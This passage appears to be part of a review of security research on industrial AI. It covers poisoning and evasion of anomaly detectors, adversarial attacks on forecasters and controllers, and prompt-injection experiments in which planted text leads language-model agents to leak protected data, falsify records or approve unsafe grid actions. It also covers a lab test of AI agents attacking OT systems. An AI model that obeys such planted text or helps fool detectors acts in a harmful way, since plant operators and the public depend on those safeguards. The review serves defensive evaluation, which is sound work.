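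The more robust methods summarise all the data at once. PCA finds the main ways in which the sensors rise and fall together, and contaminating one record in a hundred barely changes these. HBOS counts how often each sensor's values fall in a given range, and rare values stay rare after a 1% addition. Each tree in the isolation forest was built from only 256 records, of which two or three would have been contaminated. LSTM-AE presumably did badly because a large neural network can learn the attack records as another kind of normal operation.

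The exact figures may not hold elsewhere because they come from a single dataset. The experiment may also exaggerate the damage to neighbourhood methods. For every detector except LSTM-AE, the researchers split the records at random between training and testing, so a contaminated training record could be one second away from a test record and nearly identical to it. An attacker who poisons the data months before an attack would not have such near-copies.

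Other choices favoured the defender. Ozbek and colleagues set each alarm threshold with clean data that included labelled attacks, which few plants have for their own process. They also didn't optimise the contamination against any detector, although they cite earlier work in which optimised poisoning distorted PCA detectors. PCA's good result shows that it tolerates unoptimised contamination, but an attacker who knows that a plant uses PCA could prepare more damaging contamination.

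### Poisoning through repeated retraining

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who optimises false sensor readings. The detector was an autoencoder that the plant regularly retrains on recent data to keep up with gradual changes in the process. The attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector. They shift the false readings slightly between retrainings to try to make a planned attack look normal. They must avoid raising an alarm at any step or causing the detector to give false alarms on genuine data, since someone would investigate.

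The researchers applied this to seven of the SWaT attacks, all of which falsify a tank level. When the detector looked at two consecutive readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods worked for all seven, using between one and 11 batches of poisoned data. Longer sequences made poisoning harder. With 30 readings at a time, one attack failed and another needed 39 batches. Ordinary detection was only slightly worse with the longer sequences, with the average F1 score falling from 0.846 to about 0.83. A lower alarm threshold also helped defend against poisoning.

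Earlier that year, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) had concluded that detectors of this kind seemed more robust to poisoning than models that classify images or malware. The later results give less reason for optimism. Kravchik and colleagues worked on recorded data and needed patience and full knowledge of the detector, but Ozbek and colleagues ruined several detectors without patience or detailed knowledge.

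### Hiding an attack from a working detector

The evasion experiments by Erba and colleagues are still among the few run on live equipment. They used WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university as SWaT. In recorded data from 82 of its sensors, the detector caught 68% of attack readings. An attacker who knew everything about the detector and falsified four sensors reduced this to 12%. An attacker who knew only the detector's type and controlled the sensors connected to one PLC reduced it to 36%.

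Such an attacker needed only 16 hours of recorded normal data to reduce the detector's recall to 24% when they had access to all the sensors.

In the live trial, the researchers manipulated the plant in five ways, and the detector flagged four of them. When they repeated the manipulations and used false sensor readings to conceal them, it flagged none. Computing the false readings took about five milliseconds, far less than the ten seconds between samples. But the attacker controlled every sensor in this trial, which is a much stronger assumption than control of four out of 82.

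Newer work shows that the problem remains. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, built a liquid-mixing process around a commercial Siemens PLC and protected it with five types of neural network. Their attacker, itself a reinforcement-learning program, slowly wore out the equipment and spoiled the product. The effect on recall depended heavily on what the attacker knew:

| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Reduction in recall |
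|---|---|
| None | 17% to 28% |
| Partial | 29% to 69% |
| Full | Up to 99.95% |

These figures give a plant a reason to keep the details of its detector confidential, although even an attacker who knew nothing about it had some success. The experiment didn't include detectors that check fixed physical rules, so it doesn't show whether they would have detected the wear. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best in processes such as blending and dosing, where small delays are normal, and less well in machinery with very tight timing.

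An attack's success can also depend on the kind of traffic. The timing attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* weakened detection on connections that carried many data packets but barely affected it on other kinds. Another method, which repeatedly queried the detector, was more successful, but it needed so many queries for each stretch of traffic that a monitored plant might notice. A reviewer who tried the timing attack only on a connection with few packets could wrongly conclude that the detector was safe.

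### Forecasters and the cost of a wrong forecast

A false forecast does harm only through the decisions that people or software base on it. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, traced the effects of an attack through to the electricity bill. Some factories save money by moving production to hours when electricity is cheap, which requires a price forecast. Kortmann and Cramer trained a neural network to forecast German prices, falsified its input data and had an optimiser use the resulting forecasts to plan production for models of four electrolysis processes in November 2024.

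One attack pushed the price forecast as far as possible from the correct values. The other aimed to turn the price curve upside down, so that cheap hours looked expensive. The first caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factories much more. If the forecast is €20 too high for every hour, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest and the schedule stays the same. A test that measures only forecast error can therefore rank the less costly attack as the more harmful one.

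The table shows the second attack at two strengths. A subtle change is about a tenth of the data's normal variation, and a large change is about half.

| Process | Monthly saving without attack | Extra cost, subtle change | Extra cost, large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

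All four processes kept more than 90% of their savings under the subtle attack. Only the aluminium plant under the large attack would have done better without flexible planning. These results are reassuring, especially as the attacker knew the forecasting model completely. The optimiser also kept production within its technical limits whatever the prices were, so the only damage was financial.

But Kortmann and Cramer decided what counts as subtle by looking at graphs of the altered data, and didn't test whether factory staff would notice the changes. If software downloads the data and plans production automatically, a large change might go unnoticed too.

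Some companies may soon use large forecasting models that a supplier has trained on data from many fields. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) examines three of these for energy forecasting. It describes how false readings from a meter could distort a local forecast and lead to wrong trades by a virtual power plant, a group of small energy sources that an operator manages as one.

### Learned controllers

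Controllers often work well despite random errors. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, tested a controller that reduces power flows when a local grid is overloaded. In simulations based on a real grid, it reduced the total size of grid-limit violations by 98.9%, and measurement noise made almost no difference. An incorrect model of the grid was a bigger problem. Like the ENEOS results, the noise result does not cover an attacker who chooses the errors.

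In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) compared how random and deliberate errors affect an AI adviser that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines, using a simulated grid with 14 nodes. The adviser's overall performance and the time until a blackout mostly stayed above 90% of normal under random errors, and also under small changes that the researchers computed mathematically at every step. When they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that could choose when to act, performance fell below 30%. This attacker changed 53 of the adviser's decisions in every 1,000 steps, while the mathematical method changed fewer than two.

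Part of that success might be easy to prevent, because the trained attacker could replace a reading with zero or a very large number, which a simple range check might catch. The simulation also carried out the adviser's decisions automatically. In the intended use, a human dispatcher would have to approve each decision and would presumably reject some of the bad ones. The experiment still shows that a controller can pass two kinds of robustness test and fail a third, so a reviewer should ask how the simulated attacker chose its changes.

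Training a controller against attacks can help it withstand them. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tested controllers that steer the turbines of a wind farm to raise its total output. The researchers trained one controller in an arms race with a series of attackers that falsified its sensor readings. Its worst result was still 8% more power than the farm would produce without steering. Two controllers trained in other ways lost 32% and 39% in their worst cases. In those cases, the farm would have produced more power with the controller switched off, which is a good argument for having a fallback and knowing when to use it.

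The training data of a controller are vulnerable as well. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers engineers who design a controller from recorded data. Let $x$ be the deviation from the set point and $u$ the controller's action. In the simplest case, with one variable, the process follows

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + b\,u(k), \qquad u(k) = K\,x(k)$$

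so each step multiplies the deviation by $a + bK$. The process is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. Take $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$. Without control, a deviation grows by 10% each step, and $K = -0.6$ would halve it.

Suppose an attacker reverses the sign of every recorded deviation. The records then fit a process with $b = -1$, in which the engineers need a $K$ between 0.1 and 2.1. In the real process, every value in that range gives a factor above 1.2, and the deviation grows faster than with no controller. The attacker doesn't need to know how the engineers will choose $K$, because any value that looks safe in the records is unsafe in the plant. Engineers would probably notice such a crude reversal, and they could guard against subtler versions by testing the controller on data from a source that the attacker could not reach.

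### False alarms in a working plant

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. If it wrongly flags one normal reading in 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it produces about 86 false alarms a day. The detectors in the recorded-data experiments of Erba and colleagues had a false-positive rate of about 1%, which would produce about 860 false alarms a day at the same speed.

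Operators may see fewer separate alarms than this, because wrongly flagged readings often occur one after another. During seven hours without an attack, the live detector at WADI gave two false alarms of ten minutes each. These took up almost 5% of the time but gave operators only two events to investigate, a rate of about seven a day. A buyer comparing products should check whether each supplier counts false alarms by reading or by event.

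The rarity of real attacks makes the problem worse. In the SWaT attack recordings, 12% of the records come from attacks. A detector with a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have an F1 score of about 0.89 there, close to the best clean result in the table of 11 detectors. If the same detector ran for a year in a plant that was under attack for a single hour, it would correctly flag 2,880 seconds and wrongly flag about 31,500. Only 8% of the flagged seconds would come from the attack, and the F1 score would be 0.15.

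An F1 score from a test dataset is therefore a poor guide to the workload in a control room. The number of false alarms per week on the plant's own data would be more informative. Engineers can reduce that number by raising the alarm threshold, but in experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, a higher threshold made the detector easier to poison. On SWaT, they could set the threshold at a quarter of its default value without causing any false alarms. Another plant would have to test how low it could set its own threshold.

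## Experiments on language-model assistants and agents in industrial work

Unlike a falsified sensor reading, a false sentence in a supplier's manual doesn't have to be consistent with other sensor readings. Prompt injection experiments measure how often planted text changes what a language model writes or, if it can use tools, what it does.

### Why a model can follow text it should only read

A well-built maintenance database keeps commands and data apart. If a technician types "close all work orders" into a comment field, the database stores the words without executing them. A language model, by contrast, receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's question and the supplier's manual as one sequence of text. Labels can show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight. But no mechanism forces it to treat the manual purely as information,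 and prompt injection exploits this weakness.

Industrial documents are a difficult case because they are full of genuine instructions. A manual tells the reader to isolate a pump before opening it, and a supplier's notice gives a new torque value. The assistant is useful only if it passes such instructions on, so its developers can't train it to disregard every command in a document. Machine-generated text can also carry an injection. *LogJack* (2026) tested instructions planted in the logs of cloud computers and found that the log format defeated every filter tried on the models' input.

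Planted text can work without looking like an attack. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked five configurations of Claude and DeepSeek models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. A planted memo claimed that the offer required the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. In 90 of the 120 sessions, the model had an explicit rule against sending some or all of these details, and in 40 of those 90 it sent protected details anyway. With the strictest wording of the rule, the two DeepSeek configurations sent no protected details, but the three Claude configurations still sent some in 8 of 18 sessions.

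The models were allowed to read the details but not to pass them on, and ordinary access permissions don't distinguish between the two. A maintenance assistant with access to the historian could make the same mistake if a supplier's support form listed a month of process data as required. But Dong and colleagues put the rule, the memo and the customer's details into a single labelled prompt, and a product that separates them more strictly might do better.

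### Six industrial document tasks

In the most directly relevant experiment, reported in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had language models turn source documents into six kinds of industrial record: standardised product data, hazard summaries from safety data sheets, maintenance work orders, summaries of suppliers' quotes, quality-control reports and customs classifications.

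They planted malicious text in two ways. In passive injection, they hid it at a random place in the source document, as a dishonest supplier could. In active injection, they added it to the end of the prompt, for which a real attacker would need some control over the software that assembles the prompt. The table lists the five aims of the planted text, with success rates for the two most resistant models and the range of average rates across the six tasks.

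| Aim | What the planted text asks for | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Ignore part of the task and do something else | 0% | 30% | 36% to 58% |
| Schema break | Use a different format from the required one | 1% | 46% | 61% to 71% |
| Exfiltration | Reveal information that should stay out of the record | 2% | 40% | 61% to 71% |
| Suppression | Leave out required information | 5% | about 63% | 27% to 78% |
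| Falsification | Replace correct information with false information | 45% | 100% | 74% to 97% |

(The figure for suppression on GPT-4o follows from that model's overall average.)

Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Success rates varied most by model, averaging 10.7% against Claude Sonnet, 55.8% against GPT-4o, and from 83.8% (Mistral-7B) to 89.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) against the three small open models. They varied much less by type of record, with averages from 59.0% for customs to 70.4% for product data and quality control.

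Active injection succeeded in 73.2% of trials and passive injection in 57.0%. Watson and colleagues suggest that text near the end of the prompt may have more influence because it is closest to where the model starts writing. The passive-injection rate is more relevant to a company that is mainly worried about its suppliers' documents.

The overall rate also depends heavily on the choice of models. Three of the five have only seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and all except Claude date from 2024 or earlier. Without the three small models, the average would be about 33%. Small models are still relevant to industry, since a plant that wants to keep its data on site may well choose a model it can run on its own computers.

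Two details of the paper are inconsistent. It reports 3,000 trials, but six tasks, five documents, five models, two routes, five aims and three wordings of each attack would make 4,500. Two wordings would give 3,000, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also lists the most resistant model as Claude 4.6 Sonnet in a table and calls it Claude Sonnet 5 in the results. These are different products, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Until someone checks the original code and outputs, a buyer can't tell which model produced the 10.7% result.

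### Why false facts are hard to refuse

Claude Sonnet never followed an override, but it accepted nearly half of the falsifications. Watson and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. An override is an open request to abandon the task, whereas a falsification is a claim that some information is wrong and needs changing, and real users make such claims all the time.

Suppose a pump's data sheet gives a maximum pressure of 10 bar, and a line further down corrects this to 16. The model should use the correction if it is genuine but not if an attacker wrote it, and the wording may be identical in both cases. Only another source, such as the manufacturer's database or the plate on the pump, could show whether the correction is genuine, and the models in this experiment had none. Better training against suspicious commands would not give them that information. Watson and colleagues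 recommend giving the software several sources to compare.

It is debatable whether accepting the falsification in active injection is an error. A correction at the end of the prompt arrives by the same route as the user's own instructions, and a model that ignored it would be a poor assistant. GPT-4o's 100% result may therefore partly reflect normal instruction-following.

The scoring method adds more uncertainty. A program searched each output for markers, such as a phrase that the planted text told the model to insert. This is quick and consistent, but a text search can't distinguish using a false value from warning about it. In one procurement task, Claude reported that the document contained an instruction to change the price to $0.01 and that it had used the real total of $11,040 instead. If the marker was the false price, the program would have counted this correct warning as a successful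 attack. In another case, Claude leaked a confidential reference number by repeating it in a warning about it.

The researchers didn't check whether the rest of each record was correct. A weak model that leaves out a hazard by accident could look the same as one that followed an instruction to suppress it. The researchers ran 150 trials without an attack, which could show how often this happens, but they didn't report the results. The source documents were also synthetic. Each of the five models wrote one document per task from a template, and the researchers edited the documents to make them realistic. Real supplier files, with scanned pages and conflicting revisions, might make planted text easier or harder to notice.

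### From a false record to a physical effect

The experiment ended once the model had written its record. For a false work order to damage a pump, a technician or another program would have to act on it, and the plant's alarms and limits would have to fail to stop the action. Watson and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen, so their 65.1% is not the probability of a physical effect. Many false entries, such as a wrong customs code, could not affect the process. A wrong pressure limit could remain in the maintenance system for years before anyone relied on it.

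Giving the model tools removes some of the steps between its output and the equipment. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command names a real line and has the correct format, so it would pass a format check. But opening the line could overload others or cut off part of the grid.

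In 500 trials under attack in Rafy's experiment, 84.2% of the proposed actions were unsafe. A random generator, not a language model, proposed these actions, and Rafy had set it to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time in order to test a safety check. The figure therefore doesn't measure how susceptible real models are.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant and used it to control real equipment in a home. They sent calendar invitations with instructions in the title to their own accounts. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the invitation, and the planted text could then make it switch on a boiler or open the windows. The attacker needed little more than the victim's email address. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling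 of links and software that looks for injected instructions. The demonstrations show that text in an everyday document could operate physical equipment through a mass-market assistant, but not how often such an attack would succeed today, or against a plant whose controllers have their own limits.

### Agents on a simulated power grid

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured physical consequences in simulation and used recent models. On sunny days, rooftop and field solar panels can push the local voltage too high, so a grid operator caps the power they may export. Xia asked three Claude models to decide on requests to raise these caps. The models could estimate the grid's condition, predict the effect of a change, read customers' smart meters, and try out part of the change before approving, reducing, rejecting or escalating the request.

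An attacker falsified the data from the solar panels so that the estimated voltage was lower than the true voltage. The smart meter readings were still accurate to within normal measurement error. In some runs the agents also received a note from an aggregator, a company that manages many small power sources, stating that no verification was needed. A separate program calculated the true voltage after each decision. The table shows the number of violations among 29 unsafe requests, and the share of the requested increase that each model allowed when the request was safe and nobody had tampered with anything.

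| Decision-maker | Violations, false data only | Violations, false data and note | Safe increase allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that trusts the estimate | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 68% |

These results are much better than Xia had predicted. The models usually read the smart meters without being told to, noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and trimmed or refused the request. Haiku approved two unsafe requests because of the note, without reading any meters. Sonnet read twelve meters before its one mistake, but all were next to the solar panels, not where the tools predicted the largest voltage rise.

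The samples are small. Haiku failed in two of 29 cases under the note, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 22%. Opus had no failures, but its true rate could still be as high as about 12%. Xia also used a single fixed note and didn't adapt it to each model's weaknesses. The unsafe requests would have exceeded the voltage limit by at most about 1.4%, so the stakes in any one case were modest.

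Mistakes in the grid's own records caused at least as much trouble as the note. When a record listed a solar unit on the wrong electrical phase, the models caused five violations in 69 unsafe requests, compared with three in 87 with the note. A company that tests its agent only against attackers would miss these errors.

Xia also passed the agents' decisions through an independent check outside the language model, which blocked every violation that the note had caused. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the more pessimistic assumption that the attacker can rewrite everything the model reads, and leaves the decision on each grid action to a simulator. Both approaches assume that injection will sometimes succeed.

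### Teams of agents

Agents that work together can pass an attacker's influence on to one another. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant with five agents in the roles of a normal crew, including a senior operator and an independent safety adviser. The attacker posed as an outside body, a manager, a supplier or an auxiliary AI agent, and could send up to ten messages in a session. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost one of its six critical safety functions.

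The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded against each. Although these rates are similar, the models were vulnerable to largely different attacks. Fifty of the attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. For example, GPT-5.4 mini was weakest against false claims of authority, while Qwen3.5 resisted those best and did worse when the attacker invented an emergency. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the test results for one model apply to another with the same overall score.

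Attacks generated separately for each model succeeded more often than a fixed set of old attacks. They caused the GPT-5.4 mini team to lose a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and the Claude Haiku 4.5 team in 37.5%. The two versions of the test used different mixes of attacks, so tailoring the attacks to each model may not explain the whole gap. Still, testing with a fixed set of old attacks probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do. A set of ten guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 6.9 percentage points for the GPT team but raised it by 2.1 points for the Claude team.

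The benchmark is better evidence about how a team of agents handles pressure and false authority than about nuclear safety. Lee and colleagues built a simplified plant that exists only as text, and a rule-based program stood in for the human who approves important actions. They also used small and medium-sized models, each with a single random seed. The results therefore don't show that one in ten attacks would endanger a real reactor.

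How agents share information affects how far an attack spreads. In the simulated robot teams of *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), instructions injected into one robot's task or camera input could lead uninjected robots on the same team to carry out harmful actions. The order of tasks in the shared prompt largely determined whether this happened. Giving each robot its own separate call to the language model reduced the spread, but a carefully written injection could still spread through the team's shared memory. Operators of a plant with a maintenance agent and a planning agent would need to know what text either agent can write that the other later reads.

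### How well current models resist injection

The leading models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

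Anthropic's Opus 5 did far better in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which the model operated a web browser with Anthropic's protections in place. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

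The number of attempts matters greatly when comparing such figures. A supplier who sends a plant one data sheet a year gets few chances to attack, but someone who can open maintenance tickets may get hundreds. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that attacks on some targets failed however often the attacker tried, while attacks on others succeeded quite easily. A buyer would want to know which of these targets the plant's own tasks resemble.

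A new model version isn't necessarily more secure than the last. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline. Anthropic then described the next version, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. A plant that lets its supplier replace the model automatically might not notice either change.

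General benchmarks also reveal little about a particular installation, even when the model is the same. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, prompts, tools and surroundings, while a fixed set of test questions usually varies only the model. The department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built a testbed called Stormbreaker for power systems and other OT. Its users can change one component at a time and measure the effect, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The July 2026 announcement contains no test results. A plant could test individual changes on a small scale by running the same planted documents through its assistant before and after every change of model, prompt or tool permissions.

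## Flaws, incidents and surveys from products and plants in use

Most laboratory attacks begin with an attacker who can already change a sensor reading or a document. In a working plant, an ordinary software flaw can provide that access. One example is a flaw in FactoryTalk Analytics LogixAI, which lets control engineers run predictive models inside controllers made by the US company Rockwell Automation.

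### An open database in a machine-learning product

Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk® Analytics™ LogixAI® Exposed Redis DB* (2025) describes a flaw listed as CVE-2025-9364 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Versions 3.00 and 3.01 of LogixAI contained a Redis database with overly permissive access rights. Redis holds data in a computer's working memory, and programs use it to store values and pass messages quickly. An attacker on the plant's internal network could have read sensitive data in the database and potentially altered data. Rockwell found the flaw in routine testing, corrected it in version 3.02 and announced it on 9 September 2025.

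CISA's *Rockwell Automation Analytics LogixAI* describes a flaw that is simple to exploit. An attacker needs neither an account nor a mistake by an employee, but must already be on the same network or a neighbouring one. CISA knew of no attack that had used the flaw.

The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which adds a term for the harm to a term for the ease of attack:

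$$6.42\,[1-(1-0.56)^3] + 8.22 \times 0.62 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71$$

The system rounds up to 8.8. The exponent is 3 because the score counts three kinds of serious harm: the attacker can read data, alter data and disrupt the service. If the attacker could only read data, the formula would give 6.5. CISA's opening summary mentions only access to sensitive information, so an engineer who read only that summary would underestimate the flaw.

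In an AI product, altering data may be worse than leaking it, because altered data can enable evasion or poisoning. Rockwell's advisory does not list what the database held, so it is unclear whether an intruder could have changed a prediction.

The fault is unrelated to machine learning and could also occur in payroll software. The repair is to restrict access to the database, and a more robust model would not have helped. Rockwell found the fault in its own testing, which is a point in favour of testing by suppliers, but only after two versions had contained it.

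### Ordinary faults and AI-specific faults

An ordinary fault lies in the code, configuration or access rights, and would be a fault even if the product contained no model. An AI-specific fault comes from how a model learns or responds to its inputs. The distinction affects who can find a fault and how the supplier can repair it.

Industrial AI also depends on products that contain no model. CERT@VDE, a German team that collects security advisories for industrial automation, lists faults in two of these. It gives a severity score of 6.5 for the first, a program that sends data from the plant's historian to the cloud. It records that a remote attacker could disable the second, a Siemens product for managing edge computers. The table also includes the calendar attack on Google's Gemini assistant for comparison.

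| Product | Possible role in an AI application | What an attacker could do | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell LogixAI | Runs models in controllers | Read and potentially alter data | Ordinary |
| AVEVA PI to CONNECT Agent | Sends historian data to the cloud | Gain access to a proxy server | Ordinary |
| Siemens Industrial Edge Management | Manages computers close to the equipment | Interrupt the service | Ordinary |
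| Google Gemini (a consumer assistant) | Reads text and operates devices | Use planted text to switch on equipment | AI-specific |

All three industrial examples are ordinary faults, but this is weak evidence that AI-specific faults are rare in industry. An advisory normally names the affected versions and the version that fixes the fault. This format works for an open database but much less well for a detector that misses consistent false readings, because every version may have the same weakness and retraining may not remove it. The supplier may also regard the weakness as a known limitation of the method and publish no advisory. A buyer can look up ordinary faults in public lists, but would have to ask the supplier for the results of evasion or prompt injection tests.

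### AI-written tools aimed at Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI against the conventional controllers that many industrial AI applications rely on. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), describes attackers who look for internet-exposed controllers that run outdated or poorly protected software. The attackers use AI to write programs that pass for legitimate monitoring tools. These programs can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and control logic. The most targeted sectors include manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food.

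The agencies believe the attackers are mainly exploring plants and testing their tools so that they can cause disruption later. They do not name the attackers or describe any physical damage from this activity. They say AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to develop such tools.

Benny Czarny, the head of the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine (*ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026) that AI makes the problem more urgent, but that the answer is still to deny attackers a path to critical systems. OPSWAT sells products for this purpose, but the agencies also mostly recommend familiar measures, such as installing patches and keeping controllers off the internet.

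Those measures can be hard to apply. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, quotes John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, on similar recommendations. Strand said that plants needed them 15 or 20 years ago, and that companies cannot easily replace or even isolate some old systems without disrupting operations. A company that adds AI to such a plant inherits these weaknesses.

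An attacker who can write to a PLC has the access needed for evasion, and one who can only read from it can still record normal data to prepare false readings. The agencies warn that outside service companies sometimes have remote access to a PLC, so the owner may not know that it is exposed.

An AI application can also make an intruder harder to spot. The agencies advise plants to look for unusual patterns of reading data and for connections from computers that engineers do not normally use to program controllers. A server that collects readings for a model may be one of those computers, and it reads data all day. Security staff need a record of which controllers the application reads and how often. Without one, they could mistake the attacker's fake monitoring tool for part of the application.

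Operators who stop trusting a plant's AI will normally fall back on its PLCs, but the advisory's list of targeted PLCs includes Siemens controllers designed for functional safety. If an attacker has altered the control logic as well as the AI's inputs, switching off the AI won't restore safe operation.

### Booz Allen's laboratory test

In October 2026, the US technology and consulting company Booz Allen reported a test in which AI carried out the attacks. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that leading AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory. The models navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. The equipment included a robot arm, according to the Japanese trade report *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達* (三村, 2026).

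The best-known result is just over 16 minutes, but accounts differ on what it measures. Townsend describes it as the time from a compromise at the edge of the network to reaching the control network. 三村 counts up to the first operation inside the control network. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, also includes the manipulation of physical equipment. A plant using the figure to plan its response time should take the definition from Booz Allen's own report, *The Offensive Frontier*.

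In all three versions, timing starts after the attacker has gained a first foothold, so the figure excludes the time needed to break in. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Vellox Labs Guile, a defence against AI-powered attacks, and promotes it alongside the report. The test is good evidence that current models can carry out such an attack in a laboratory, but it does not give a success rate against working plants with their own staff and defences.

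三村 lists authenticated connections to SCADA among the dangers. An AI application may need such a connection to fetch readings or send set points, and an intruder who takes over the application's server may be able to use the connection without stealing another password. If an application only gives advice and only needs to read data, write access adds unnecessary risk.

An attacker could also move fast enough to enter the network and change an application's inputs between reviews if an operator checks its recommendations once per shift.

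### What operators report about incidents

Surveys cover far more plants than advisories do, but most depend on sponsors that sell security products. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, released its ninth annual survey of industrial security on 10 November 2026. The survey's author, Jason Christopher, also works for Energy Impact Partners (SANS, 2026). *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) lists the survey's seven sponsors: Acronis, Claroty, Corsha, Dispel, Dragos, Fortinet and OPSWAT.

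Of the 696 practitioners in the main survey, 34% reported a confirmed cyber incident in their control systems over the past 12 months. Of these incidents, 72% involved downtime and 13% affected safety. Ransomware was involved in 31%, and stolen or misused login details shared by IT and OT were also involved in 31%. These published categories do not separate out incidents that involved an AI application.

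Other surveys produced very different figures. In Claroty's survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders, *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has*, 58% reported an attack that affected operations in the past year. The share was 77% in a Ponemon Institute survey for Siemens Energy, described in TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege*.

The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions of different people. SANS counted confirmed incidents in control systems, whereas the Siemens Energy figure also includes any compromise that lost confidential information from OT. A board can conclude from these surveys that incidents are common, but no single percentage gives the probability of an attack on its own plant.

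Comparisons between years also need care. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the SANS incident rate was 1.7 times that of 2025. Hinton gives the 2025 rate as 22%, which would make the ratio about 1.5, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The sample also roughly doubled from the 330 or so professionals that SANS (2025) surveyed, so some of the increase may reflect a different mix of respondents.

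The detection figures have a similar problem. Respondents in 2026 detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, and Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* compares this with more than 50% in earlier years. But SANS described the 2025 figure as "nearly half". Detection seems to have slowed, though perhaps by less than the summaries suggest.

### The missing attacks on industrial AI

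None of these advisories, tests or surveys describes a confirmed attack on an AI application in a working plant. Such attacks may be rare, victims may fail to recognise them, or companies may keep them quiet. There is some evidence for each explanation, and all three can be true.

The simplest explanation is that there may still be few AI applications worth attacking. Demain, an industry expert quoted in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, describes AI adoption in industry and critical infrastructure as limited. He sees predictive maintenance, anomaly detection and optimisation tools entering OT, while some organisations are piloting assistants based on language models. This is one person's judgement, and adoption varies greatly between companies, with K-water already using AI at 43 plants.

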